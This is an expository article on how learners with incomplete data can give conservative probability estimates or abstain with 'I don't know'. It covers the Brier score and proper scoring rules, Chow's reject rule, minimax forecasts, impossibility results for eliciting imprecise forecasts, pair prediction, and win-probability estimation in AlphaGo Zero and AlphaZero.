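# Conservative estimates and "I don't know" answers in machine learning with incomplete data

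## What a learner should output where the data give no answer

A machine-learning system, or learner, fits a rule to recorded examples and applies it to new inputs. The examples seldom include every input the learner will meet. A chess program's training games reach only some of the possible positions. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. A user may ask a language model for a birthday that its training text never mentions. These learners have partial information, meaning that they get feedback on only some inputs, actions or outcomes, and that feedback does not determine the rest.

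Many different outputs on the missing cases fit the training data equally well, so the designer has to choose what the learner should output there. One choice is a conservative estimate, a number moved toward a cautious value where data are thin. The cautious value can be in the middle, such as a fifty percent chance of winning, or the worst case, such as a lower bound on the value of a move. The designer can also let the learner abstain by explicitly answering "I don't know." Weather forecasters, statisticians and engineers of character-reading machines worked out much of the underlying theory for their own purposes between 1950 and the early 1980s.

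### Why the training loss does not fix every output

Training usually means minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the learner's outputs are from the recorded outcomes. For example, a program might estimate the probability p that the player to move will win from a given kind of board position, ignoring draws. Suppose its records contain 200 games from a common kind of position, of which the player to move won 180, and two games from a rare kind, both won by the player to move. It has no games from a third, unseen kind.

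Let the loss be the sum of (p − y)² over the recorded games, where p is the program's output and y is 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat. For the common kind, the loss is 180(1 − p)² + 20p², which is smallest at p = 0.90, the observed win rate. For the rare kind, it is 2(1 − p)², which is smallest at p = 1. The unseen kind has no recorded games, so its observed win rate is 0/0, which is undefined, and the loss is the same whatever the program outputs there.

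A training objective is well-posed if its optimum exists, is unique, and does not jump when the data change slightly. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced these conditions in 1902. For the unseen kind, the optimum is not unique, since every output p between 0 and 1 does equally well. It is also unstable, because a tiny amount of data can move it to 0 or 1. Suppose the program records one game of the unseen kind and gives it a small weight w in the loss. If the player to move won, the loss is w(1 − p)² and the optimum is p = 1, however small w is. If the player lost, the optimum is p = 0.

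The program still outputs something for an unseen position. In a neural network all positions share the same adjustable weights, so training on the common kind also changes the output for the unseen kind. The result may be a sensible guess or may reflect little more than the weights' random starting values, and we cannot tell which from the training loss. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on fresh data of the training type. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They tested systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In every application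 they found systems that performed equally well on the ordinary test set but differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary test misses.

For the unseen board position, the training data favour no output over any other, and only a further assumption can pick one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures this underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions outside it. Misleading data are a different problem, because they favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous.

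### Three repairs for the board positions

The uniform prior is a simple assumption that moves estimates towards the middle. It treats every win probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any game. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each is after the recorded games, gives the estimate (wins + 1)/(games + 2), a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. This is equivalent to adding one win and one defeat to the record for every kind of position.

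| Kind of position | Games | Wins | Observed win rate | (wins + 1)/(games + 2) | Output with an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0.50 | "I don't know" |
| Rare | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | "I don't know" |
| Common | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.90 | "This wins" |

The imaginary win and defeat make the objective well-posed by adding (1 − p)² + p² to the loss for each kind of position. This term has a single minimum at p = 0.50, so 0.50 is the optimum for a kind with no games. One win with weight w moves the optimum to (w + 1)/(w + 2), which is close to 0.50 when w is small. The added term has little effect on the common kind, which has 200 real games and only two imaginary ones.

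A worst-case estimate for the unseen kind is 0, the lowest win probability consistent with the record. This target is as definite as 0.50, and for kinds with some data a lower confidence bound serves the same purpose. The two cautious estimates can lead to opposite moves. Suppose the program must choose between a move into the unseen kind and a move into a well-known kind that wins 40% of the time. It chooses the unseen kind if it uses the middle estimate, since 0.50 is more than 0.40, but the known kind if it uses the worst-case estimate. A worst-case estimate is also a poor forecast if read as a probability, because it gives both players a win probability of 0 when computed for each of them, although one has to win.

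A program that abstains gives no number. In the table, the program answers "this wins" only when its estimate exceeds 80%, so it abstains on the unseen and the rare kind. Whether it abstains still depends on how it computes its estimates. With the raw win rate, it would answer confidently on the rare kind, where two wins in two games give 1.00, and would have no estimate to compare with the threshold on the unseen kind. The choice of prior also matters. The Jeffreys prior, another standard formula, adds half a win and half a defeat instead of one of each. This gives 2.5/3, or 0.83, for the rare kind, so the program answers. The two priors give estimates within a third of a percentage point of each other after 200 games, but after two games their estimates fall on different sides of the threshold, and nothing in the record shows which is right.

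The middle estimate and the 80% rule also fail to distinguish an unseen kind of position from an evenly balanced one. A fourth kind with 100 wins in 200 games would also get an estimate of 0.50, and the program would abstain on it too. More data would remove the uncertainty about the unseen kind, which is called epistemic, but most of the uncertainty about the balanced kind is chance in the outcome, and another thousand games would leave its estimate near 0.50. A lower bound does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the unseen kind and somewhat below 0.50 for the balanced one.

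### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability estimate is harder to judge than an answer, because a single win is compatible with a forecast of either 0.30 or 0.90. Forecasters therefore look at many cases together. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster to explain its stronger and weaker forms. The weakest form requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. The statistician Philip Dawid's form, from 1982, requires that it rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other forecast probability.

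A forecaster can meet even Dawid's requirement without distinguishing any case from any other. If the player to move wins half of all positions, a program that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing a move because every position gets the same number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the missing quality sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. Their example is a forecast of the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July that repeats the temperatures recorded on that date in past years. They write that such forecasts are "calibrated by construction, but often lack sharpness".

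A scoring rule rewards calibration and sharpness together by giving each forecast a number once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − y)² for a forecast p and an outcome y of 1 or 0. Lower is better. It is the same squared error that served as the training loss above. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. To see why his score has this property, let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes. The expected score of announcing p is

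q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. If a forecaster earns points equal to the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then a forecaster that believes a win has a 60% chance does best to announce 100%.

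A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on every position, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are both 0.25. Suppose instead that a program can distinguish two equally large groups of positions, and that the player to move wins 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. If the program forecasts 0.90 and 0.10, its average score is 0.09. Both forecasts are calibrated, so the difference of 0.16 comes entirely from sharpness. If the player to move wins 70% of all positions, the constant 50% still scores 0.25 but is no longer calibrated, while a constant 70% would score 0.21. The minimax argument for 50% is that it scores 0.25 under either outcome, whereas any other forecast does worse under one of them.

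All strictly proper scores have the same ideal forecast, but they can rank other forecasts differently. If the true win rate of the rare kind of position is 95%, the raw estimate of 1.00 has an expected Brier score of 0.05, which is better than the cautious estimate's score of about 0.09 at 0.75. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, reverses the ranking. The cautious forecast averages about 0.34, while the raw forecast's score becomes infinite at the first defeat. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to depend on how the forecasts will be used. A designer who trains on the logarithmic score has a strong reason to move small-sample estimates away from 0 and 1. The reason is weaker with the Brier score, and in this example moving the estimate to 0.75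 makes the expected score worse.

No proper score determines what a learner should output for the unseen kind of game. Waghmare and Ziegel prove, for forecasts that depend on an input, that minimising a strictly proper score recovers the true probabilities "almost surely" under the distribution that generates the inputs. The theorem doesn't cover inputs that this distribution never produces, and a forecaster can change its output on them without changing its expected score. More games from the same source would improve the estimate for the rare kind, but not for a kind that the source never generates.

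### When "I don't know" scores better than an answer

Abstention needs a scoring rule of its own, because under ordinary right-or-wrong marking a guess can only help. Give a right answer 1 point, abstention 0 points, and a wrong answer a penalty of L points. A learner whose best answer is right with probability p expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering. This is more than 0 exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this value t, the confidence threshold: the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. Turned round, the equation gives the penalty that produces any desired threshold:

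L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99, so it rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1. The 80% rule for the board positions corresponds to a penalty of 4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, which does not fit its formula.

The rule for when to abstain is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated character recognition by machine as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimal rule for rejecting an input and related the error rate to the rejection rate. In the usual modern statement, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected penalty is 1 − p, so the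 learner should answer only if p exceeds 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version for any number of possible answers, in which the learner abstains if the most probable answer has a probability of at most 1 − c. The penalty for abstaining may differ from input to input.

Chow's cost and the penalty L describe the same choice, with t = 1 − c. Costs of 0 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer are equivalent to rewards of 1, t and 0. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for test questions. Subtracting t from each reward and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the scores with a penalty. An examiner may therefore tell test-takers either that an error loses 3 points or that abstaining earns 75% credit, without changing the best strategy.

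With two possible answers, the rule divides the probability scale into three zones. At c = 0.2, the program should output "this wins" if the probability of a win is above 0.8 and "this loses" if it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a method can learn these zones directly, without estimating exact probabilities, because the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

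When a question has only two possible answers, the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a penalty below 1 for a wrong answer never makes abstention worthwhile. The blogger Yvain describes an exam with this flaw in *Shut Up And Guess*. It had 150 true-or-false questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "don't know" and a deduction of half a point for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering beats abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above one third, and a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. A classmate who marked thirty questions "don't know" was giving up about 7.5 points, or 5% of the total. Yvain explained this to about five friends and persuaded none of them. This is only an anecdote, and Yvain's explanation, that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, is a guess. It does show that a scoring rule determines the best strategy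 but doesn't guarantee that a person or system will follow it.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the learner knows the relevant probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. The abstract of *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimates contain such errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The rare board position has the same problem on a small scale, since its estimate is 1.00, 0.83 or 0.75 depending on the formula. Separate thresholds can correct for estimates that are consistently too high in one class, but they cannot supply a probability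 for a kind of position with no games.

### Coverage and error rate

Two measures describe a system that may abstain: its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its error rate on those answers. Raising the threshold for answering lowers both, so the learner makes fewer mistakes but abstains more often. Research on this tradeoff is often called selective classification, which *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces to El-Yaniv and Wiener.

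Suppose the program receives 100 new positions of each kind, and the player to move wins 50 of the unseen kind, 75 of the rare kind and 90 of the common kind, matching the estimates. For each position, the program either outputs "this wins" or abstains.

| Kinds on which the program answers | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Total score, penalty 2 | Total score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
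| All three | 100% | 28% | 45 | −125 |
| Rare and common | 67% | 17.5% | 95 | 25 |
| Common only | 33% | 10% | 70 | 50 |

With a penalty of 2, the threshold is two thirds, and the program should answer on the rare and common kinds. With a penalty of 4, it should answer only on the common kind. If nobody can say how large the penalty for an error should be, the designer can set a limit instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers two such formulations alongside Chow's. In the bounded-improvement model, the designer caps the error rate and seeks the highest coverage. A cap of 20% would lead to the middle row of the table. In the bounded-coverage model, the designer sets a minimum coverage and seeks the lowest error rate.

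A learner can trade coverage for accuracy only if its estimates differ between cases. The program that outputs 50% for every position answers everything when the threshold is below one half and abstains on everything when it is above. Calibration does not help here, because the program needs sharper estimates.

Coverage is also easier to check than the error rate. The designer can compute coverage from the program's outputs before any game ends, but the error rate depends on the outcomes. For the unseen kind, the figure of 50 wins in 100 came from the prior alone. If the player to move in fact wins only 5 of those 100 positions, answering on all three kinds produces an error rate of 43%. If the player wins 95 of them, the error rate is 13%, and a program that abstained on the unseen kind has withheld 95 correct answers. The error rate on the common kind, estimated from 200 games, is 10% in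 both cases.

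## Fifty percent as the safest single forecast

A forecaster sometimes has to give a single number for an event whose probability it does not know. It cannot pick the number with the best expected score, because that score depends on the unknown probability. It can instead use the minimax rule, which chooses the forecast whose worst expected score, across every probability the forecaster has not ruled out, is least bad. Under the Brier score, this forecast is 50% when the probability could be anything, but it may be different when the forecaster can narrow the probability to a range.

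### The worst case under the Brier score

Let q be the true probability of the event and p the forecast. The expected Brier score, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², can be rearranged as

p² + q(1 − 2p).

For a fixed forecast p, this is a straight line in q, so its highest value over any range of q is at one end. If p is below 1/2, the line rises with q, and the worst score is (1 − p)², at q = 1. If p is above 1/2, the line falls, and the worst score is p², at q = 0. Both scores are higher than 1/4. At p = 1/2 the term containing q vanishes and the expected score is 1/4 for every q, so 1/2 is the only minimax forecast.

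Now suppose the forecaster knows that q is between 0.6 and 0.9. For any forecast p above 1/2, the worst case is q = 0.6, where the expected score is (p − 0.6)² + 0.24. This reaches its minimum of 0.24 at p = 0.6. A forecast of 1/2 scores 0.25, and a lower forecast can do worse because q may be 0.9. The safest forecast is therefore 0.6, the point in the range nearest 1/2. If the range includes 1/2, the safest forecast is 1/2.

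Choosing the value in the range nearest to 0.5 is a conservative estimate. If the range includes its endpoints, the objective is well-posed, in that moving an endpoint slightly never moves the forecast by more than that amount. The philosopher Jon Williamson's Objective Bayesianism gives the same number by a different method. *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2023) explains that it takes the interval the evidence supports and adopts the probability with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the outcomes. The paper also notes that if the evidence shows only that the probability is above 0.5, the optimum does not exist, because no admissible value is nearest to 0.5.

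"Safest" here has a narrow meaning, as a comparison of three forecasts for the range from 0.6 to 0.9 shows.

| Forecast | Expected score if q = 0.6 | Expected score if q = 0.9 | Worst case | Largest excess over the best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| 0.75 | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.023 |

The last column shows regret, which is how much worse a forecast does than one made by someone who knew q. For the Brier score, regret is (p − q)², and the midpoint of the range, 0.75, minimizes the largest possible regret. The minimax rule gives 0.60 instead because it includes the loss due to chance in the outcome, which is greatest when q is near 1/2. A forecaster who mainly wants to be close to the true probability should prefer the midpoint. The safest forecast is also poorly calibrated. If a forecaster announces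 0.6 for many events whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9, about 75% of them will happen.

A forecast that is safe under the Brier score can lead to an unsafe bet. Radzvilas and colleagues simulated players who watch four tosses of a coin of unknown bias and then decide whether to bet on the fifth, over many rounds. At a price of δ, a bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining pays nothing. For example, suppose the price is 0.7 and a player knows that the probability of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9. If the player uses 0.6 as a single forecast, a bet on tails appears to gain 0.1 on average, but if the true probability is 0.9, the same bet loses 0.2 on average. A player who applies the worst case to the bets themselves would abstain, since either bet can have a negative expected payoff.

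In simulations by Radzvilas and colleagues, players who reasoned from intervals could match a standard Bayesian player who started from the uniform prior, but only with particular decision rules and thresholds for accepting an interval.

### Monty Hall with an unknown host

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. A car is equally likely to be behind each, and the other two doors hide goats. The host knows where the car is and opens a door the contestant did not pick, always revealing a goat. The contestant must then say how likely the car is to be behind the door they picked. The usual solution assumes that a host who could open either door chooses at random. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust probability updating*, ask what the contestant should say without that assumption.

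Suppose the contestant picked door 1 and the host opens door 3. Let a be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, the only case in which he has a choice. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 is a/3. The probability that the car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3 is 1/3, because he has no alternative when the car is there. The probability that the car is behind door 1, given that the host opens door 3, is therefore a/(1 + a). This is 0 if the host avoids door 3 whenever he can, 1/3 if he chooses at random, and 1/2 if he always prefers door 3.

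The probability for door 1 ranges from 0 to 1/2, so the rule for ranges would give 1/2. But this rule does not account for the fact that the host cannot create the contestant's worst case both when he opens door 2 and when he opens door 3. If he always opens door 3 when he can, the probability for door 1 is 1/2 when he opens door 3 but 0 when he opens door 2. Van Ommen and colleagues therefore compare complete strategies. Before the host opens a door, each strategy fixes a forecast for every door he might open.

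Suppose the contestant gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 whichever door the host opens. The Brier score is (2/3)², or 4/9, in the third of games where the car is behind door 1, and 1/9 in the rest. The average is 2/9, or about 0.22, while a constant forecast of 1/2 scores 0.25, and neither average depends on the host's habits. No other strategy can guarantee 2/9, because 1/3 is the true probability when the host chooses at random, and any other forecast then has a worse expected score. The safest forecast is therefore 1/3 for the contestant's door and 2/3 for the other closed door.

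The guarantee covers the whole game, not each door the host might open. If the host always prefers door 3, the forecast of 1/3 has an expected score of about 0.28 in the games where he opens that door, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 1/2. It makes up the difference in the games where he opens door 2. The calculation assumes the host is an opponent who wants the contestant to predict badly. Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that such opponents are rare, but the guarantee also covers a lazy host, or a process that withholds data for no reason. It holds only if the contestant knows the initial probabilities of 1/3.

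The answer is the same for the logarithmic score and for many other losses. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that if every message from the host leaves at most two outcomes open, the same way of choosing messages is worst for the contestant under every loss in a large class. These losses must treat the outcomes symmetrically, and the lowest expected loss must be finite and vary continuously with the probabilities. When only two outcomes remain, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, which limits how much the results can differ between such losses. With a strictly proper loss, the contestant should announce the probabilities that result from this worst way of choosing messages. Under the improper score that equals the probability given to the actual outcome, the safest announcement gives the other closed door a probability of 1.

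A second class, matroid games, has the same property. It includes every game in which the host rules out exactly one outcome, however many remain. Any other game has initial probabilities for which the Brier and logarithmic scores require different worst hosts, provided the game does not split into independent parts and no message is contained in another. One example splits an unpicked door into two half-doors, each with a probability of 1/6. The host opens either the remaining whole door or both half-doors. Under the logarithmic score, the safest forecast for the contestant's own door is still 1/3 in both cases. Under the Brier score, the split changes that forecast to about 38% if the host opens the half-doors and about 28% if he opens the whole door.

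### What a single number leaves out

"Even odds" depends on how the outcomes are divided. With n outcomes and no information about them, the safest forecast under the many-outcome Brier score is 1/n for each. The probability that White wins a chess game is then 1/2 if the list is "win" and "no win", and 1/3 if it is "win", "draw" and "defeat". Giving 1/2 to every outcome separately does not avoid the problem. In a race with six horses, these forecasts add up to 3 and their Brier scores to 1.5. A forecast of 1/6 for each horse, which reflects the fact that exactly one will win, scores about 0.83 in total. But if only the favourite's forecast is scored, the safest number is 1/2 again. The designer must therefore fix both the list of outcomes and the score before the minimax rule gives a definite target.

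A single number also doesn't distinguish known even odds from missing data, as with the balanced and the unseen board positions. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth International Symposium on Imprecise Probability* (2017), the economist Dionissi Aliprantis compares good and poor data about a coin. With good data, the observed share of heads settles at 0.5. With poor data, an apparent head shows only that the true signal is between 0.2 and 1, and an apparent tail only that it is between 0 and 0.8. If heads and tails appear equally often, even unlimited tosses show only that the true average is between 0.1 and 0.9.

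The safest forecast is 0.5 for both observers, but they should not act alike. Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The first observer can expect to gain 0.05. The second observer's average result could be anywhere from a loss of 0.35 to a gain of 0.45.

Researchers who study partial identification ask whether an adviser with partial data should give a range instead of a single forecast. Their field, associated with the economist Charles Manski, studies what can be learned from data that confine a quantity only to a range. Aliprantis uses the example of a high school counsellor who advises minority students on whether to attend a selective college. The school has not tracked its graduates, or has sent few of them to such colleges, so its records cannot determine an advisee's chance of graduating from college. The counsellor can give a range, or can combine the records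 with colleagues' opinions and conflicting published estimates to reach a single probability.

Suppose the records put a student's chance at the selective college anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and the student's chance at the alternative is 0.55. The minimax forecast for the selective college is 0.5, which favours the alternative. The midpoint is 0.6, which favours the selective college. A student who hears only one of these numbers is in effect taking the counsellor's decision rule as evidence. The range shows that the records do not settle the matter, but it leaves the student without a recommendation, and a range from 0 to 1 would be correct but useless. If the counsellor must give one number, it is better to include the range and explain how the number was chosen.

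In his own solution, Aliprantis drops worst-case rules and looks for the single belief that better data would have produced, using other people's opinions to approximate it. This requires a model of how those people interpret what they see, and he shows that choosing that model is itself an ill-posed problem.

### Why scores on single outcomes cannot reward a report of ignorance

A designer who wants a model to report ranges would need a loss that makes the model's true range its best report, as a strictly proper score does for a single probability. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for such imprecise forecasts. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) cites further impossibility results and recovers them in its own framework.

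The range from 0.6 to 0.9 shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose someone extends the Brier score to ranges and claims that the result is strictly proper. A forecaster who is certain that the probability is exactly 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24 from reporting 0.6. Reporting the range must give this forecaster a higher (worse) expected score, or there would be no reason to be exact. A second forecaster knows only the range. Since the probability may be 0.6, the worst-case expected score for honestly reporting the range is also above 0.24. Reporting exactly 0.6 lowers the worst case to 0.24, so a forecaster who guards against the worst case does better by concealing the range.

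A forecaster who averages evenly over a range of probabilities centered on 0.75 has the same expected score for any report as one who is certain the probability is 0.75, and so does best to report exactly 0.75. A forecaster with no rule for weighing the probabilities in the range often cannot rank two reports, because one scores better for some of those probabilities and the other for the rest.

Singh and colleagues get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker tells the forecaster how they may turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging it or by preparing for its worst case. If the forecaster knew exactly which rule would be used, it could tailor its report to that rule, so the decision-maker announces only the probability of using each one. Singh and colleagues then construct a randomised score that is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts.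 As a rough example, suppose the decision-maker may act on either the lower or the upper end of the range. A report of exactly 0.6 would work for the lower end but not the upper, so the forecaster has to get both ends right. The method needs a decision-maker whose possible rules the forecaster knows, which a dataset of inputs and outcomes does not provide.

Machine-learning researchers have also trained models to output a second-order distribution, which is more informative than a range because it assigns a probability to each possible value of the unknown probability. A wider distribution indicates more epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have usually trained these models on single outcomes, with a loss that rewards accuracy and penalizes departures from a uniform distribution. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023)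 concludes that there "seems to be no loss function" that rewards faithful second-order reports in the way that proper scores reward faithful probabilities.

Two beliefs about a coin are enough to see why. Under the first, the coin is certainly fair. Under the second, its chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the two are equally likely. Both beliefs give a single toss a 50% chance of heads. For any second-order report R, the expected loss under either belief is therefore

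½ × loss(R, heads) + ½ × loss(R, tails).

Any report that is best for the first belief is also best for the second, so no loss can make "certainly fair" the only best report for one and "0.9 or 0.1" the only best report for the other. This holds for any network size and any number of coins in the training data, as long as each coin is tossed once and the loss compares the report with that toss. A penalty toward the uniform distribution can still produce wide distributions, but their width then reflects how strong the designer made the penalty.

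Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026. Waegeman returned to it that February in a position paper with Jiménez and Jürgens. In the title, they call methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". *Can we trust our models?* (2026) addresses the calibration of second-order classifiers.

### Two outcomes for each input

The impossibility argument fails if the learner sees two tosses of each coin. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict pairs of independent responses to the same input. The title refers to a student in an exam, who gains from looking at a neighbour's answer only if they do not already know the answer themselves. The model likewise predicts the second response given the first, and any change in its prediction measures what it had not learned about that input.

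Suppose one model has information showing that its coin is fair. Another has a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and no information showing which.

| | Known fair coin | Coin with a 90% or 10% chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the first toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of two heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Probability of heads after one head | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Variance of the unknown probability | 0 | 0.16 |

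The 0.41 is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², and dividing it by 0.50 gives 0.82. The variance is the first forecast times the change in the forecast, or 0.50 × (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the distance from 0.5 to either possible bias.

Pairs of outcomes also let an outsider check a forecaster. The squared error on a single outcome, (y − p)², includes both the forecaster's error and chance variation. With two independent outcomes from the same coin, the expected value of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) is (q − p)², where p is the forecast and q is the true probability, because the chance variation averages out. For a forecast of 0.5, these products average 0 for a fair coin and 0.16 for the biased ones. Johnson and colleagues use such products, on examples held back from training, to construct confidence intervals for the probability of a two-outcome event without assuming anything about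 its form. Earlier work had shown that useful intervals of this kind are impossible when each input has only one outcome.

Their main theorem is that a model with calibrated predictions of pairs also gives the correct average variance of the true probability over the inputs it cannot tell apart. The resulting intervals can be wide. To guarantee that at least 95% of coins with a 50% forecast have a true chance of heads within 0.1 of one half, the reported variance must be at most 0.0005.

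The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label, so a model had to distinguish images that people find ambiguous from images that it had not learned to recognise. They also built a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image. The table compares each method's predicted squared error with its actual squared error, summed over the classes.

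| Method | Predicted, original | Actual, original | Predicted, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Second-order distribution trained on single labels | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, better of two versions | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks predict the same small error on both versions, although their actual error nearly triples. They tend to agree even when they are all wrong. Pair prediction tracks the actual error closely, and on the original images it matches the eight networks' accuracy of 94.9%. These test images came from the same source as the training images, so the comparison does not show how the methods behave on unfamiliar images.

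The same idea gives a rule for abstention, based on the probability of a response before the model sees a copy of it divided by its probability afterwards. This ratio is 1 for the fair coin and 0.61 for the biased one. If the model's pair predictions are calibrated and it answers only when the ratio exceeds 0.95, at most 5% of its answers will be ones that the true source would never give. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the ratio for "That's an even number" was 0.53. Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the theoretical bound. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed responses had ratios of about 10,000.

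Pair prediction needs at least two independent responses to the same input. A designer can ask two people to label an image or replay a game from the same position, but cannot rerun an election. The guarantees also hold only on average over inputs from the source that supplied the pairs. As with proper scores, they don't cover a kind of board position that this source never generates.

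## Win probabilities in game-playing programs

Chess and Go programs cannot search most games to the end, so they have to estimate who is winning partway through. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, and AlphaZero, its successor for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, make this estimate with a value network. The network takes a board position and outputs one number, v, between −1 and 1. The programs' designers also had to choose a label for training games that stop early and a value for moves that the search has not yet tried.

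### How a game result becomes a probability

AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights and learns by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After each game, every position in it gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training minimises (z − v)², along with a term for predicting good moves. If the player to move wins with probability q, the average label is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, and this is the v with the lowest expected loss. The win probability is therefore

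q = (1 + v)/2.

An output of 0.8 means 90%, and an output of 0 means 50%, which is also the minimax forecast under the Brier score.

The training loss is the Brier score on a wider scale. Converting v and z to the range from 0 to 1 divides the squared error by four, and Silver and colleagues do this when they report the network's error on professional games.

Chess games can also end in a draw, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) labels 0, so AlphaZero's v estimates the expected result. In chess, (1 + v)/2 is then the expected score, with a draw counted as half a point, not the chance of winning. An endgame that is certain to be drawn has v = 0, and so does a position that the player to move wins half the time and loses half the time. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program based on AlphaZero,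 can distinguish these positions because, according to its *Alphazero Primer*, its network outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Its search uses the win probability minus the loss probability.

### Training games that stop early

An AlphaGo Zero training game ends when both players pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves. Human scoring rules may give no definite result if the game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. AlphaGo Zero therefore scores its training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which define a score for any board. Every game gets a label, but the label can differ from the result that further play would have produced, because stones that are certain to be captured still count as alive if they are on the board when the game stops.

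Resignation also replaces an unknown result with an assumed one. AlphaGo Zero resigns when its search value falls below a threshold, and the game counts as a loss. To check this assumption, the designers turned resignation off in 10% of the training games and let the program play them to the end. The program then adjusted the threshold so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

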